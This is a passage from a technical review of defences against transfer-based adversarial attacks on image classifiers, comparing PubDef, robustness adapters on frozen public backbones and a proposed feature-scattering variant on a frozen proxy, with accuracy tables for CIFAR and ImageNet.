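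PubDef differs from the earlier method mainly in its choice of proxies. Tramèr and colleagues used ordinary networks with different architectures. Sitawarin and colleagues found that a proxy's training matters more than its architecture, and they sort public models into four groups: ordinary training, adversarial training for ℓ∞ budgets, adversarial training for ℓ₂ budgets, and training for robustness to corruptions such as blur. They take one model from each group, starting with the most robust where that applies, and replace it if another model in the group produces stronger attacks. For CIFAR-100 and ImageNet they found too few public ℓ₂ models, so they used three groups.

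On CIFAR-10, leaving out the ℓ₂ model lowered accuracy under the strongest attack by 28.5 points, and leaving out the corruption-robust model lowered it by 31.7. Leaving out either of the other two lowered it only slightly. Training on up to 24 proxies instead of four raised accuracy under attack by only about one point and lowered clean accuracy by about one point. This agrees with the small benefit that Tramèr and colleagues got from a third proxy, and suggests that adding proxies helps little as long as the first few are of different kinds.

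The test combined 24 public models with 11 attack algorithms, and the table gives accuracy under the most successful of the 264 combinations. The second row shows the most robust white-box defence on the RobustBench leaderboard with the same architecture. TRS trains several networks to have dissimilar gradients, and here it is combined with adversarial training.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked |
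|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 0.0% | 81.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| White-box adversarial training | 85.3% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 32.8% | 63.0% | 36.2% |
| TRS | 86.9% | 66.7% | 63.9% | 39.1% | not tested | not tested |
| PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% | 76.2% | 50.8% | 78.6% | 63.0% |

PubDef's accuracy under attack is 12 to 27 points higher, and it loses much less clean accuracy. It was trained only on PGD examples from three or four proxies, but the other attacks lowered its accuracy by only 1.7 points more on CIFAR-10, 1.8 on CIFAR-100 and 7.6 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, attacking four public models jointly left PubDef with 91.7% accuracy and was less effective than attacking the best single one.

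Sitawarin and colleagues choose the best of the 264 attacks once for the whole test set, but the attacker they consider could try several on each image. These figures are therefore upper bounds even for that attacker, and the stricter scoring that feature scattering's reviewers wanted for restarts would probably give less than 88.6% on CIFAR-10.

PubDef's robustness does not hold outside its threat model. White-box PGD with enough steps reduces its accuracy to 0%. Square Attack reduces it to 55.2% after 100 queries and 8.8% after 1,000, compared with 77.9% and 67.3% for the white-box defence. Adding random noise to each input, an existing protection against query-based attacks, raises accuracy after 1,000 queries to 79.8% for PubDef and 78.9% for the white-box defence. An undefended network with the same noise gets 66.2%, so most of the protection comes from the noise.

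Sitawarin and colleagues concede that a well-funded attacker could train a private proxy model and perhaps get past the defence. The method and its source models are public, so the attacker could train their own PubDef network as the proxy. Mądry and colleagues' FGSM-trained network fell to zero accuracy on PGD examples made on a copy trained the same way, and something similar could happen to PubDef.

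The method takes less time than white-box adversarial training when training runs for more than 20 epochs. Let T be the time for one epoch of white-box adversarial training with ten attack steps. Making four adversarial versions of every image on each of four proxies takes a one-time 16T. Each training epoch then takes 0.2T, so 50 epochs take 26T in total instead of 50T. A developer who trains several networks can reuse the same examples.

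### When the proxy shares the target's backbone

Developers often build a classifier from a public backbone, a large network that someone else has trained, and add or adjust only a small part. The attacker then has most of the target model. If the backbone gives features B(x) for an image x, and the target's final layer gives one class the score w·B(x), the gradient of that score with respect to x is Jᵀw, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the features. The attacker knows J exactly and has to guess only w. They can train their own final layer, which will probably resemble the target's if the task is the same. They can also ignore w and distort B(x) as much as possible, as Naseer and colleagues do with VGG.

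Arakelyan (2024), in *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning*, devotes a chapter to this risk for image classifiers. The experiments train a separate proxy for each combination of facts an attacker might know about how the target was built, and measure how well each proxy's examples transfer. They also attack the backbone itself, and compare knowing the weights with knowing everything except the weights. The chapter reports that such knowledge affects the quality of the attack, and its title, *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, states the general finding.

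A defender can also use the shared backbone as a training proxy. *Robustness Feature Adapter for Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2025, a different group from the one behind *Skip Connections Matter*) inserts a small trainable module, an adapter, between two blocks of a frozen backbone. The attacker knows the backbone but not the adapter, which the owner could encrypt.

During training, the adapter splits the backbone's features into two parts. A classifier on the robust part is trained to predict the true label for both clean and perturbed inputs. A classifier on the non-robust part is trained to predict the true label for clean inputs and the backbone's wrong label for perturbed ones. Another loss term pulls the robust parts of the clean and perturbed features together and pushes them away from the non-robust parts. After training, only the robust part is used.

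The training attack raises the frozen backbone's classification loss, so it uses labels. One version changes the image, and another changes the features after an early or middle block, which avoids computing gradients through the blocks before that point. Visibility gives a natural limit for changes to an image but not for changes to features, so Wu and colleagues set the feature perturbation budget in proportion to the features' average size. When they used the same proportion for all blocks, accuracy under transferred AutoAttack was 92.9% with perturbations to the first block's features and 37.8% with perturbations to the third's. With a larger budget for the third block, as in the table below, accuracy for the third block rose to 92.8%.

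The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy for a WRN-28-10 when the attacker computes adversarial examples on the public backbone. PGD and AutoAttack use ε = 8, and the CW attack here limits the perturbation's overall length instead.

| Defence | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 85.7% | 84.6% | 84.6% | 85.4% |
| Adapter, trained on changed images | 94.3% | 97.9% | 93.8% | 65.8% |
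| Adapter, trained on changed features | 93.8% | 93.1% | 92.8% | 46.5% |
| Adapter and backbone, trained on changed images | 94.5% | 98.7% | 93.6% | 79.3% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that their method beats the alternatives by a large margin. This is true against PGD and AutoAttack attacks, but PGD training is far better against CW. Two of the adapters also score higher on PGD examples than on clean images, which is the usual sign of label leaking. The version trained on changed features doesn't show this sign. The attack uses the true label, and the backbone that produces the perturbations never changes, so the adapter can learn during training what each class's perturbation looks like. Freezing the proxy prevents the degenerate minimum but may make leaking easier.

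With an adapter on the undefended backbone, accuracy was 92.8% when the attacker had only the backbone, but 2.5% under white-box AutoAttack, which also uses the adapter's gradients. Nearly all of this robustness therefore depended on keeping a small module secret. On backbones that were already robust, the adapter raised white-box AutoAttack accuracy from 48.4% to 51.6% for a PGD-trained one and from 67.9% to 72.2% for a stronger one, but lowered accuracy under PGD by one to two points. Training on changed features took 0.44 seconds per batch, about a quarter of the time for PGD training.

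### Scattering on a frozen proxy

The two methods could also meet directly. The trainer would compute the scattering distance on the features of a frozen proxy and train the target on the resulting images. With φ for the proxy's weights, the objective is

min over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ L(θ, x′ᵢ, yᵢ), where x′₁, …, x′ₙ maximise D(φ)

D(φ) is the optimal transport distance between the proxy's features for the clean and perturbed batches. The only change from feature scattering is that φ replaces θ in the distance. None of the studies above trained a classifier this way. Naseer and colleagues used a similar method, with label-free feature attacks on a frozen proxy, but they trained a purifier and didn't use a transport plan. What follows is therefore reasoning from related results.

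The clearest gain from a frozen proxy is that it avoids the degenerate minimum that remains possible in feature scattering, because the network in training has no influence on the attack. The weight update is also exact for the examples it uses, because they don't depend on θ.

Training would also take less computation. Zhang and Wang's 200 epochs need 400 gradients per image, half of them for the attack. A trainer who stores four perturbed versions of each image, as PubDef does, and takes ten steps for each would need 40 gradients for the attack and 200 for the weight updates, not counting training the proxy. The transport plan needs a batch only during the attack, so later batches could mix the stored images freely. The trainer would have to apply random crops and flips to the image and its perturbation together.

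The main drawback is that the examples are weaker, because the attack raises a feature distance instead of the loss, and does so on the proxy instead of the target. In the linear model of transfer, a perturbation that agrees with the sign of the loss gradient on a share p of the inputs has 2p − 1 times the white-box effect. Suppose the target's own scattering direction agrees with its loss gradient on 70% of inputs, which gives 40% of the white-box effect, and the proxy's scattering direction agrees with the target's on 75%, which alone would give 50%. If the disagreements are independent, the proxy's direction agrees with the target's loss gradient on 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 60% of inputs. This gives 20% of the white-box effect, the product of 40% and 50%.

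Naseer and colleagues measured how well the scattering attack transfers and compared it with their own attack. The table gives the target model's accuracy on ImageNet photographs at ε = 16.

| Target | Clean | Scattering attack | VGG feature attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 95.3% | 60.4% | 5.3% |
| Inception v4 | 97.7% | 64.2% | 5.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 96.1% | 68.8% | 16.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 100.0% | 71.0% | 14.1% |
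| Inception v3, one-step-trained | 95.1% | 72.2% | 25.9% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble-trained | 97.8% | 88.6% | 58.0% |

Scattered images fool ordinary networks about a third of the time and the ensemble-trained network much less often. The two attacks differ in the layer they use and the distance they measure, and possibly in the source network and the number of steps, so the table can't show which difference matters. But the VGG attack and FSPGD both transferred best from middle layers, while scattering uses the logits, so the obvious first change would be to move scattering to a middle layer of the proxy.

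Against white-box attacks, the combination would probably do worse than feature scattering. PubDef's accuracy falls to 0% and that of the adapter on an undefended backbone to 2.5%, and ensemble-trained networks also fail under iterative attacks. Feature scattering keeps about 36% accuracy under AutoAttack and its successors, presumably because its perturbations change with the network. Periodically replacing the proxy with a recent copy of the target would recover some robustness, but would also bring back some of the target's own distortions.

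Feature scattering might do well against transfer attacks, but it isn't clear that it would add anything to PubDef. PubDef trains on ordinary label-guided PGD, and the 264 attacks used to measure its accuracy include those from one algorithm that distorts hidden features. The kinds of proxy mattered much more than the choice of attack.

Leaving out the labels might reduce the leaking seen with Wu and colleagues' adapter. It wouldn't remove the risk, because a good proxy's logits largely determine the class, and with frozen weights the relation between class and perturbation stays the same throughout training. The random start and the other images in the batch would weaken that relation.

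That influence depends on the layer. A frozen, well-trained proxy gives images of one class similar logits from the first batch, so the plan would spread each image's weight over its class throughout training. In a middle layer, two photographs of the same class can still have different features, and an image's nearest match is probably its own perturbed version. If that match's transport cost is lower than another's by only 0.1, the usual Sinkhorn setting of 0.01 gives it about 22,000 times the weight. The plan would then be almost one-to-one, and the method would amount to Naseer and colleagues' attack with a cosine distance.
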